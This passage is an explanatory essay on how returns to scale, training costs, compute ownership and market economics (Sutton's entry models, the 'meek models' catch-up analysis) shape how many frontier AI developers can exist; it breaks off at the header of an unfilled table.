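# How the number of frontier AI developers depends on returns to scale

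## Scaling, the frontier and three scenarios

Frontier AI developers are the organisations whose best models are at, or within a stated distance of, the highest level of capability yet reached. In late 2026 there are few of them. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, share the top places in a widely used public ranking, and a larger group, much of it Chinese, follows some months behind. How long the leading group stays that small depends on returns to scale, meaning how much an AI system improves with more computing power and how much that improvement is worth. If multiplying computing power keeps producing valuable gains, only organisations that can pay for the largest projects will stay at the frontier. If the gains fade, smaller ones may catch up. Developers may also shift spending from training models to running them, which changes who has the advantage but does not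 obviously make the group larger.

The number of frontier developers matters to anyone who wants to limit or supervise AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a shared measure of progress as a step towards "pacing", which means deliberately delaying the date at which AI of a given capability arrives. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes a scheme in which companies would adopt common limits and each would promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Such a promise is easier to negotiate and monitor among three companies, where each has two others to watch, than among twenty, where each has nineteen. A larger group also has more companies that might refuse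 and overtake those that keep their word. Governments face a similar problem, because a team of inspectors large enough for five companies cannot cover fifty. A rule that applies only above a given amount of computing power also misses developers who use less.

### What computing power buys

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set them in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as solving maths problems or writing code, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make whatever earned a good score more likely.

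Both stages use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took 4×10^25 FLOP, or 72 days on 16,000 high-end chips. Inference compute is the computing power used to run the model afterwards, for customers or within the developer. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference every time somebody uses it.

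The standard measure of pretraining is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, defines it as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; if the probability were one quarter, the loss would be 1.39.

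Loss falls in a regular way as compute rises, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that pattern:

L(C) = A·C^(−α) + L₀

Here C is training compute in FLOP and L is the loss. L₀ is a floor, the part of the text that no model could predict however large it was. A and α are constants that researchers fit to data, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7, values that go back to DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla. With those numbers:

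| Training compute | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.143 | 1.843 | 15.8% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.100 | 1.800 | 16.5% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0.070 | 1.770 | 17.0% |

Each tenfold rise in compute removes about 30% of the loss that is still removable, because 10^(−0.155) is roughly 0.70. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 lowers the loss by 0.043, and the next step lowers it by 0.030 while using ten times as much compute. These shrinking gains are called diminishing returns to scale. Halving the removable loss takes nearly 90 times the compute.

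A gain of 0.7 percentage points per token is small, but it compounds over a long text. On a passage of a thousand tokens, a fall of 0.043 in loss per token means that the larger model assigns the actual text a probability more than a billion billion times as high as the smaller model does. The formula does not predict whether anyone would notice the difference in use.

### Technical and economic returns

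Technical returns to scale are the rise in capability when a developer multiplies compute. Loss is a stand-in for capability, and sometimes a poor one. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve between loss and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. On such a curve, the same fall in loss raises the score much more in the middle than at either end. OpenAI's models have also improved unevenly. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on the company's test set, and according to Pachocki, a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The test set consists of OpenAI's own code, so these figures can't be compared with those in the table above.

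RL complicates this further because it can raise capability without changing the pretraining loss. In Kaplan's example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than the reasoning model o3, even though its loss was clearly lower, at 0.876 against 0.902. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as the open-weight frontier. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the closed models at the top.

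Economic returns to scale are the increase in revenue or strategic advantage a developer gets from multiplying its spending on compute. They can be large where technical returns are small, and vice versa. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) credits coding and agent work with lifting Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. It also describes the fear that if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the cost, the leader could keep its technical lead but lose its margins.

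The value of a better model depends on the task. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already do not justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. A further fall in a model's loss is worth nothing to a business that wants its emails summarised. A trading firm or a chip designer may pay heavily for a slight edge over a rival, and a government that fears falling behind may pay even more. Diminishing returns in the scaling law therefore do not settle how many developers there will be. Developers can keep racing at great expense for small technical gains if being slightly ahead is valuable enough, but investors will not fund even a large gain if customers are content with last year's model.

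### Three ways to count frontier developers

One can define frontier developers as those at the top of a ranking, those within a fixed capability lag (the time a follower needs to match a level the leader has already reached), or those that have trained a model above a compute threshold. These rules give different lists when applied to public models in November and early December 2026.

| Rule | Developers who qualify |
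| --- | --- |
| First on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Anthropic |
| First on the GDPx benchmark | OpenAI |
| Within five points of first on the Intelligence Index | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| No more than 90 days behind | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| No more than 180 days behind | The same three, Moonshot and Amazon, at least |
| A model above 10^25 FLOP | OpenAI and Meta, at least |
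| A model above 10^26 FLOP | Uncertain; most Claude models of 2026 fall short |

The Intelligence Index averages a model's results on tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 65. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third at 60. Three weeks earlier, Google's best model had scored 50 and the leader 58, so a rule that counts only developers within five points of the leader would have left Google out. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on GDPx, which Kan and colleagues built from tasks in fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design and biology. If the frontier means the best score available at each price, it includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta but not Google.

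A change in the test can affect how far followers appear to trail the leader as much as a change in the models can. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that on 1 September the best open model trailed the closed leader by 3 points on the Artificial Analysis index, and open models ranked fifth through eighth. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of the index, and the gap grew from 3 points to 12.

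Counting developers by lag converts scores into dates, which avoids arguments about what a point is worth. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the best public closed model of 93 days earlier, and Amazon's Ergo matched the best of 177 days earlier. Google qualifies because Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher than the model that led the Intelligence Index in late October. The total of five is a minimum, because Raschka gave current lags only for the leading Chinese and the leading American open-weight model.

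Which developers count as frontier depends heavily on the cut-off. Moonshot was 64 days behind when it released Kimi's weights on 4 November, which put it inside a 90-day limit, but a month later it was outside the limit even though its model had not got any worse. The lag also depends on the skill being measured. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that even the top open-weight model was further behind on cyber tasks than Kimi or Ergo was on general capability.

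All these lags refer to public models. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November one scores well above Fable 5.2. A follower three months behind the public frontier may therefore be considerably further behind the best existing model.

A compute threshold measures what went into training a model, which has become a poorer guide to its capability. Lawmakers have used both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as thresholds. GPT-4, at about 2×10^25 by Epoch AI's estimate, and Llama 3.1 405B are both above the lower threshold but now far behind the frontier, so a count at 10^25 includes developers whose best work is years old. Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders' estimates had generally been too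 high. A count at 10^26 could therefore miss frontier models from the company that tops the ranking. Few developers publish their training compute, so anyone using a compute threshold has to rely largely on estimates.

### Continued scaling, slowing scaling and the shift to inference

The scenarios differ in which quantity changes.

Under continued scaling, training compute (C in the formula) keeps multiplying, and each multiplication still yields a useful gain. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the compute used in frontier training runs was growing about fourfold a year. It judged that runs of 2×10^29 FLOP would be technically feasible by 2030, with electric power most likely to be the first obstacle. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 and, on the Chinchilla constants, would remove about three quarters of the removable loss that remained at GPT-4's compute. It would cost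 far more than most organisations can raise.

Under slowing scaling, each multiplication of training compute yields a smaller gain, until developers no longer find it worth the price and growth in C slows. A shortage of power, chips or money can also slow growth in C, even if the gain per multiplication stays the same. Both cases belong to this scenario, but they affect followers differently. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute ends up close behind if returns shrink. If supplies run short instead, that developer stays as far behind as before, and can catch up only by obtaining more compute while the leader cannot.

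Developers put a growing share of their computing power into running models rather than training them, letting models reason for longer, make many attempts at a problem or work in teams. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes for each task in the index at the model's highest setting. Gundlach and colleagues adopt the simple hypothesis that a model with half the training compute performs equally well if it gets twice the inference compute. If something like that holds, a developer can make up for a smaller training run by paying for more inference compute on every task.

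Recent history does not fit any one of these scenarios neatly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress in that time came from RL and reasoning. Yet during much of the same period, from April 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose almost twice as fast as before. This looks like slowing returns to pretraining together with a move towards RL and inference.

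Pretraining progress then sped up again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he grants that OpenAI's test set is small.

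If the acceleration is real, steady growth in compute cannot explain it, because the scaling law with fixed constants predicts smaller falls in loss each year. Either OpenAI's training runs grew abruptly or its methods improved. Anthropic's figures make better methods a plausible explanation. If training compute had grown fourfold each year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest runs would have reached about 3×10^27 FLOP by late 2026, but most of that year's Claude models used less than about a thirtieth of that. OpenAI plotted its losses against dates. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training FLOP, which would help considerably in distinguishing the two explanations.

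## How rising costs limit the number of developers

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Water mains are the usual example, because a second set of pipes under the same street doubles the cost and serves no extra homes. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable AI models also tends toward natural monopoly. A foundation model is a large model that customers can adapt to many tasks. Its developer pays for chips, data and staff before selling anything, but each answer costs very little to produce. If the up-front bill is $1 billion, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a rival with 10 million has to recover $100. The same model can also write code and plan holidays, so its developer can spread the bill across industries.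 They expected very few leaders at the frontier and intense competition among the developers behind them.

A year later the market looked highly competitive. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 developers whose models had outranked the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users vote between two models' answers. The top model would have beaten the second-ranked model only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leaders' prices barely covered their running costs. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling interchangeable products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

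Fierce price competition can help bring about a natural monopoly. When the price equals the running cost, sales cover none of the cost of training, so every developer loses money unless somebody else pays. A firm that foresees this stays out of the market. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (Polo, 2016), a survey of the theory, reports that tougher competition after entry generally leaves room for fewer firms when the cost of entry is fixed. A price war among several AI developers can therefore last only as long as investors or parent companies are willing to fund it.

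### A fixed cost of entry

*Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (John Sutton, 2007; first published in 1991) works out how many firms a market can hold. In the simpler of two models, customers spend a fixed total S on the product. Each firm pays F to enter, and the N firms that enter then choose how much to produce.

Take a firm that produces enough extra to raise total supply by 1%. Because customers' total spending is fixed, the price falls by about 1%. The firm earns its margin on the extra units but loses 1% of the price on everything it was already selling. The gain and the loss balance when the firm's margin, as a fraction of the price, equals its share of the market. With N identical firms:

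- each firm has a share of 1/N, so its revenue is S/N;
- its margin is also 1/N, so it keeps S/N² after running costs;
- firms go on entering until that only just pays for entry, S/N² = F.

Rearranging gives N = √(S/F), the formula that Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, take from Sutton.

If market size S is 100 and entry cost F is 4, the market can support five firms. Each takes in 20, spends 16 on running costs and has 4 left to cover entry. If F rises to 25, the market can support only two firms. Each takes in 50, spends 25 on running costs and has 25 left to cover entry, and the price rises from 1.25 times the running cost to twice the running cost. For five firms to survive at the higher entry cost, the market would have to grow to 625. The number of firms depends on the ratio of market size to entry cost, so rising entry costs reduce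 the number only if they grow faster than the market.

### When firms can buy higher quality

AI developers choose how much to spend, and they spend more to have better AI models than their rivals. In Sutton's second model, where firms also choose how much to spend, a firm picks a quality u and pays an up-front cost proportional to u^β. β measures how steeply cost rises with quality. Doubling quality multiplies the cost by 4 if β = 2 and by 1,024 if β = 10. Customers buy the product with the most quality per dollar.

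A firm with k times its rivals' quality is in the same position as a firm that makes the rivals' product at 1/k of their running cost. The rule that margin equals market share still holds, and all the shares have to add up to one. Together these give the better firm a share of

1 − (N−1) / (k(N−1) + 1)

Its profit before subtracting the up-front cost is S times the square of this share. When k = 1, the share is 1/N, and the profit is S/N² as before.

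Now let one firm raise its quality by 1% while the others stay where they are. Its profit before the up-front cost rises by 1% of 2S(N−1)²/N³, which is what one gets by differentiating the expression at k = 1. Its up-front cost rises by β% of F. The firm has no reason to change its quality when the two are equal:

2S(N−1)²/N³ = βF

Entry again continues until S/N² = F. Putting S/N² in place of F makes S cancel, and leaves 2(N−1)²/N = β. Multiplying out the square and dividing by two gives

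N + 1/N − 2 = β/2

| β | Cost of doubling quality | Number of firms | Each firm's up-front cost as a share of the market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 times | 2.6 | 15% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 6.9 | 2% |
| 20 | About a million times | 11.9 | 0.7% |

The number of firms depends only on β, not on the size of the market. If the market doubles, being ahead is worth twice as much, so existing firms double their spending and a newcomer has to match it. A higher β means more sharply diminishing returns, which leave room for more firms. When each improvement costs far more than the last, firms stop outspending one another sooner, and the amount a newcomer has to spend stays small relative to the market.

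Nobody has measured β for AI, so the table is an illustration rather than a forecast. The result also depends heavily on what customers count as quality. Suppose, arbitrarily, that quality is the inverse of the loss a model could still remove. The Chinchilla constants then make β about 6.5, which gives five firms. If customers instead valued a model in proportion to the square of that quantity, β would halve and there would be room for three firms, because the economic returns would change even though the scaling law would not.

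Real markets combine some unavoidable entry cost with optional spending on quality. In Ford and Stern's numerical example, the number of firms rises as the market grows, until it reaches about three. As the market grows further, firms start to invest in quality and their number slowly falls. Customers still benefit from this growth, because quality rises faster than price.

The cap on the number of firms isn't universal either. Polo uses a simpler model in which firms compete through advertising and a parameter γ measures how strongly customers respond to it. As the market grows without limit, the number of firms approaches γ/(γ−1), which is two for γ = 2 and six for γ = 1.2. If γ is one or less, the number keeps growing with the market. For AI, this means a larger market will support more frontier developers only if customers care fairly little about which developer is slightly ahead.

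### What frontier development costs

The most careful public study of training costs, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), is now dated. It covered 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. The cost of the chips and energy used in the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). GPT-4 was the most expensive, at $40 million. If costs kept growing at that rate, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

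The $40 million covers only the value that the chips lost while GPT-4 was training on them. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. An entrant can rent chips or resell them, so it risks much less than the purchase price. Economists call a market contestable if a newcomer can enter and leave without losing its investment, and in such a market even a lone supplier has to keep prices low. Renting chips brings AI a little closer to that. But a developer can't recover its other costs if a project fails, especially salaries and the cost of failed experiments. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in most detail, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost, including their equity. They also estimated that development took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run.

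Some forecasts were much steeper. Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*, a summary of a November 2024 talk by Korinek, projected that training costs would reach $10 billion per model in 2026 and $1 trillion by 2030 if the trend continued. Anthropic's training costs, at least, have not followed that path. Most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, and even a run of that size would cost about $200 million at GPT-4's cost per operation. The true figure is probably lower, because chips have become cheaper per operation since GPT-4 was trained.

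Frontier developers spend far more on compute in total than on one final training run. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic's compute spending was reportedly rising from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate what a newcomer would need to spend to enter. They still suggest that a newcomer's main problem is paying for years of experiments and staff, rather than for the final run.

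The market has grown quickly too. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In Sutton's first model, growth like that would allow more firms even with costs rising several-fold a year. In the second, developers spend the new revenue on staying ahead, and the number of developers does not change. OpenAI and Anthropic seem closer to the second model, since both have used their growth to sign contracts for more computing power.

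### Who has the computing power

An entrant also has to obtain chips. Epoch AI estimates that 2.7 times as much computing power was installed worldwide in 2025 as in 2024, and that the total stock roughly tripled. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as the standard unit. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million of those were probably running.

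| Developer | Estimated computing power at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | A little under 2 million |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Perhaps half of the 2.3 million that Meta owned |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| World total in operation | 12 to 16 million |

These five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems such as those that choose what people see on social media. The estimates for Google and Meta are the least reliable, because neither company publishes how it divides its chips between frontier AI and other uses.

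Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. In Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025), Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, says three companies control two-thirds of it. Use can be less concentrated because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also rent to others.

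At the end of 2025, the world had enough chips for several more developers of OpenAI's size. That may change, because OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's computing power and both sets of growth rates continued, they would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. A newcomer would then have to outbid them for chips, and the price of renting one had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Further fourfold growth would also require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

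Having chips does not guarantee a place at the frontier. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site.

### Different products and patient owners

Two assumptions in Sutton's models are not quite true of AI: that all customers want the same thing, and that every firm has to cover its costs.

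When products suit different customers, firms compete less directly, and each can charge the people who prefer its product enough to recover its costs. Some developers sell small models that run on a phone, and others sell cheap ones. This supports more developers, but few of the extra ones are at the frontier if the frontier means the highest capability. Differences among the leading models have been modest, and Korinek and Vipra describe them as close substitutes. A general-purpose model can also compete in a specialist's niche. A developer can keep customers without having a better model. INET's *Neural Network Effects* points to the effort of switching from a familiar system and to the data that a popular model collects from its users, both of which favour developers that are already large.

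Subsidies are a bigger problem for the economic models. Meta earns its money from advertising and could afford to give its Llama models away. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues more generally that the largest technology companies can absorb short-term losses on AI that others can't. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place on the leaderboard 17 months after its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can enter. Governments also provide subsidies, so far mostly for chip production: more than $50 billion under a 2022 American law, €43 billion under a European one, and $47.5 billion through China's latest fund. A government that wants its own frontier developer for strategic reasons may not require it to make a profit.

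A subsidy's effect on the number of firms depends on its form. In the first model, a grant of 21 towards an entry cost of 25 leaves each firm paying 4, and the market can hold five firms instead of two. In the second model, if a government pays half of whatever each firm spends on quality, the cost of entering and the cost of getting ahead both fall by half. The equation for N stays the same, so the number of firms does not change, but each firm spends twice as much. Tax credits for research or cheap electricity for everyone could easily work this way. An owner who accepts a loss every year adds a developer until the money runs out.

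### What a bust would do

Funding has looked less certain since the autumn of 2026. In early November, AI shares lost $2.5 trillion in a week, according to Hernandez's *Everyone's Worried AI Will Kill Everything. The Giants Are Waiting* (2026). Lower share prices make it harder to raise money, and they may also mean that investors expect a smaller market. In Sutton's first model, if market size (S) falls from 100 to 36 while the fixed cost (F) stays at 4, the number of firms falls from five to three.

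Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that three in four technology booms that needed a physical buildout ended in a bust, with a median fall in share prices of 58% within three years of the peak. An important difference between AI and those booms is that AI's customers are already paying. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, but that it would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the cost of those committed for the next two years.

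Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the Panic of 1873 the railroad industry consolidated, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American track, as Kshirsagar recounts in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. Absorption has already happened in AI on a small scale. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the developer Inflection in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

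The firms most likely to survive a bust are those with large profits from other businesses. Kshirsagar names Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. Only Google is among the three current leaders, so a bust could remove the other two while sparing some of the developers behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic might be absorbed by the companies that rent them chips. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* argues that deals trading cloud services for shares already tie leading developers to firms they might otherwise displace. These ties have loosened somewhat, since OpenAI has added Amazon and Google as suppliers alongside Microsoft, and Anthropic now rents from at least four companies.

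A bust could also let newcomers buy chips cheaply, but several things would have to go right. The chips would have to stay useful. Kshirsagar gives them one to three years and thinks two-year-old chips would be comparatively worthless after a crash. This is probably too pessimistic. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose value only as fast as newer ones improve, which leaves them with about half their value after two years and 38% after three. A crash would push prices lower still, but that would help buyers.

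The chips would also have to reach new owners. Large cloud companies that still have cash when everyone else is selling can outbid a newcomer, unless regulators stop them from buying. The newcomer would need electricity, experienced staff and enough money to keep operating after the purchase. The old chips would have to be good enough to train a frontier model, which is more likely if returns to scale are shrinking or if better algorithms have reduced the compute required.

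The telecom crash of the early 2000s is a hopeful precedent, because later internet businesses used the optical fibre laid before it. Many more companies could use the fibre cheaply after the crash, but a handful of large carriers ended up owning the networks. Similarly, cheap computing power after an AI bust might go mostly to businesses that run existing models. Kshirsagar sees open-weight models as the asset most likely to survive a crash in a form that others can build on, because they cost almost nothing to copy and don't wear out.

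## Whether diminishing returns let smaller developers catch up

A developer that never raises its budget can still train a better model each year, because chips become cheaper and researchers find methods that need less compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Gundlach and colleagues, concludes that a leader whose spending keeps growing would pull away from such a developer at first, but that diminishing returns would later bring the two almost level. If so, the high cost of frontier development would keep the number of capable developers small only for a while. The same three researchers and two colleagues have since found that the paper's conclusion depends on how one measures performance.

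### How the gap widens and then closes

The follower, or "meek" developer, always has $1,000 to spend on training a model. The leader starts with the same $1,000 but multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year for the follower and 3.92 × 3.57 ≈ 14-fold for the leader.

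Putting both into the scaling law gives the difference in loss after t years:

ΔL(t) = A·[(g_a·g_h)^t·C₀]^(−α) − A·[(g_a·g_h·g_i)^t·C₀]^(−α)

Here g_a, g_h and g_i are the yearly growth factors for algorithms, hardware and the leader's investment. C₀ is the 10^20 FLOP that $1,000 buys at the start. The floor L₀ drops out because it is the same for both developers. With the Chinchilla constants:

| Years | Leader's spending as a multiple of the follower's | Follower's removable loss | Leader's removable loss | Gap |
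| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

At first the leader's loss falls faster. After a few years the leader has little removable loss left, while the follower still has plenty, so the follower's loss now falls faster. The gap is widest at the moment when both fall at the same speed:

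t* = ln[ln(g_a·g_h·g_i) / ln(g_a·g_h)] / (α·ln g_i)

The natural logarithms of 14 and 3.92 are 2.64 and 1.37. Their ratio is 1.93, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.658. Dividing by 0.155 × 1.27 puts the widest point at 3.3 years. An older scaling law from 2020 has α = 0.057 instead of 0.155, which moves the widest point to 9.1 years. Gundlach and colleagues round this to about 10.

The formula for t* does not include the starting budget, so rich and poor followers take the same time to fall furthest behind. That time is counted from when the follower's budget was the largest anyone was spending, which for $1,000 was 2017. A developer that had kept to GPT-4's compute budget since March 2023 would have been furthest behind in mid-2026, and only by about 0.03, because it started much further down the curve.

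The result looks worse for the follower if we measure the gap in time. After ten years, the follower has the effective compute that the leader had after 5.2 years, so it is 4.8 years behind. After twenty years, it is 9.6 years behind. The follower therefore eventually reaches the frontier if that means scoring within a few points of the leader, but gets further from it every year if that means matching the leader's level of six months ago.

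The leader's spending can't keep growing at this rate. By year 20, a single training run would cost about $110 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. Gundlach and colleagues therefore also modeled investment that stops growing after five years, and found that this made little difference to the loss gap. With the constants above, the gap in year ten would be 0.064 instead of 0.088.

The delay stops growing once spending is flat. The ratio between two developers' compute then stays fixed, and shared gains bring the smaller developer to each of the leader's past levels after a constant delay. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would stay 1.7 years behind, and one with a hundredth would stay 3.4 years behind. To be within 180 days, a developer would need about half the leader's compute. So slower scaling would put many developers within a few points of the leader, but hardly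 any within a few months unless they had another way to catch up.

### What the benchmark data show

Loss doesn't directly measure how useful a model is to customers, so Gundlach and colleagues used an S-shaped curve to convert it into scores on the MMLU exam. The gap in scores also rises and then falls, but it lasts longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row. If the leader gets 80% of single questions right and the follower gets 70%, the leader has a 33% chance of getting five right in a row, about twice the follower's 17%.

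They also calculated how much human text an ideal observer would need to tell, with a 5% chance of error, which model predicts it better. The number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the loss gap, which gives 13 when the gap is widest, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. They take the rising number as a sign that the models are becoming indistinguishable, but 220 tokens is only a long paragraph. A person would need much more text because, unlike the ideal observer, they don't know the exact probability each model gave to every token.

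Real prices fit the argument well. Gundlach and colleagues used a 2025 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis to compare the best overall score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, with the best score among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens. The two scores converged quickly. This helps customers, but it is weak evidence about the number of developers, because the leader can sell both the cheap model and the expensive one.

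The data on training budgets are inconclusive. Developers seldom publish their budgets, so Gundlach and colleagues used the number of parameters as a rough substitute, which developers disclose only for open models. Parameter counts can mislead, because a developer can train a small model on an unusually large amount of data or on the outputs of a bigger model. On this measure, the gap between small models and the best ones seemed to be constant or growing. That may be consistent with their equation. They estimate that seven-billion-parameter models were at the frontier in about 2023, which would put the widest gap around 2027. However, the largest gap they observed came in 2023–24, which is too early to fit the equation.

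### Measures with and without a ceiling

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) extend the argument from loss to any performance measure that changes smoothly with compute and never worsens as compute grows. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between leader and follower eventually shrinks to zero, whatever the exponential rates at which their compute grows, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

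Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because the leader's advantage shrinks as both developers approach that limit. Once the follower scores 99 on a test with a maximum of 100, the leader can be at most one point ahead, even with a billion times as much compute.

A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. With natural logarithms, log log C rises only from 4.05 at 10^25 FLOP to 4.75 at 10^50 FLOP, and squaring the compute again would add another 0.69.

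When two developers' compute, C, grows exponentially at different rates, the gap between them closes only on measures that grow more slowly than log log C. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, compute grows 3.92-fold a year for the follower and 14-fold for the leader. The logarithm of compute then rises in a straight line for each, 1.93 times as steeply for the leader, so the gap on a measure that follows log C widens by the same amount every year. Taking the logarithm again turns the ratio of 1.93 into a difference, so the gap on a measure that follows log log C settles at 0.66.

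The result for measures without a limit requires that, beyond some point, the measure's growth relative to log log C either never slows down or never speeds up. Otherwise, a measure could rise in equal steps spaced farther and farther apart in compute. Its average growth would be slow enough to pass the test, but the same gap would reopen each time the leader reached a step before the follower.

In practice, we can assume the leader stays ahead on almost any measure that grows without limit. The square root of log log C grows without limit, and the gap on it does eventually shrink toward zero, but at the growth rates above, that gap is still widening after a hundred years.

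### One software trend, two answers

Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents to write code. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks and accepts a certain rate of failure. Both want better models, but the success rate on a fixed task can't exceed 100%, while the length of a task has no limit.

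They illustrate this with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues assumed that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months and that the follower, starting level with it at GPT-4 in March 2023, moves along the same path at about 55% of the speed. Their formulas give:

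| Date | Leader's success on a four-hour task | Follower's success on a four-hour task | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
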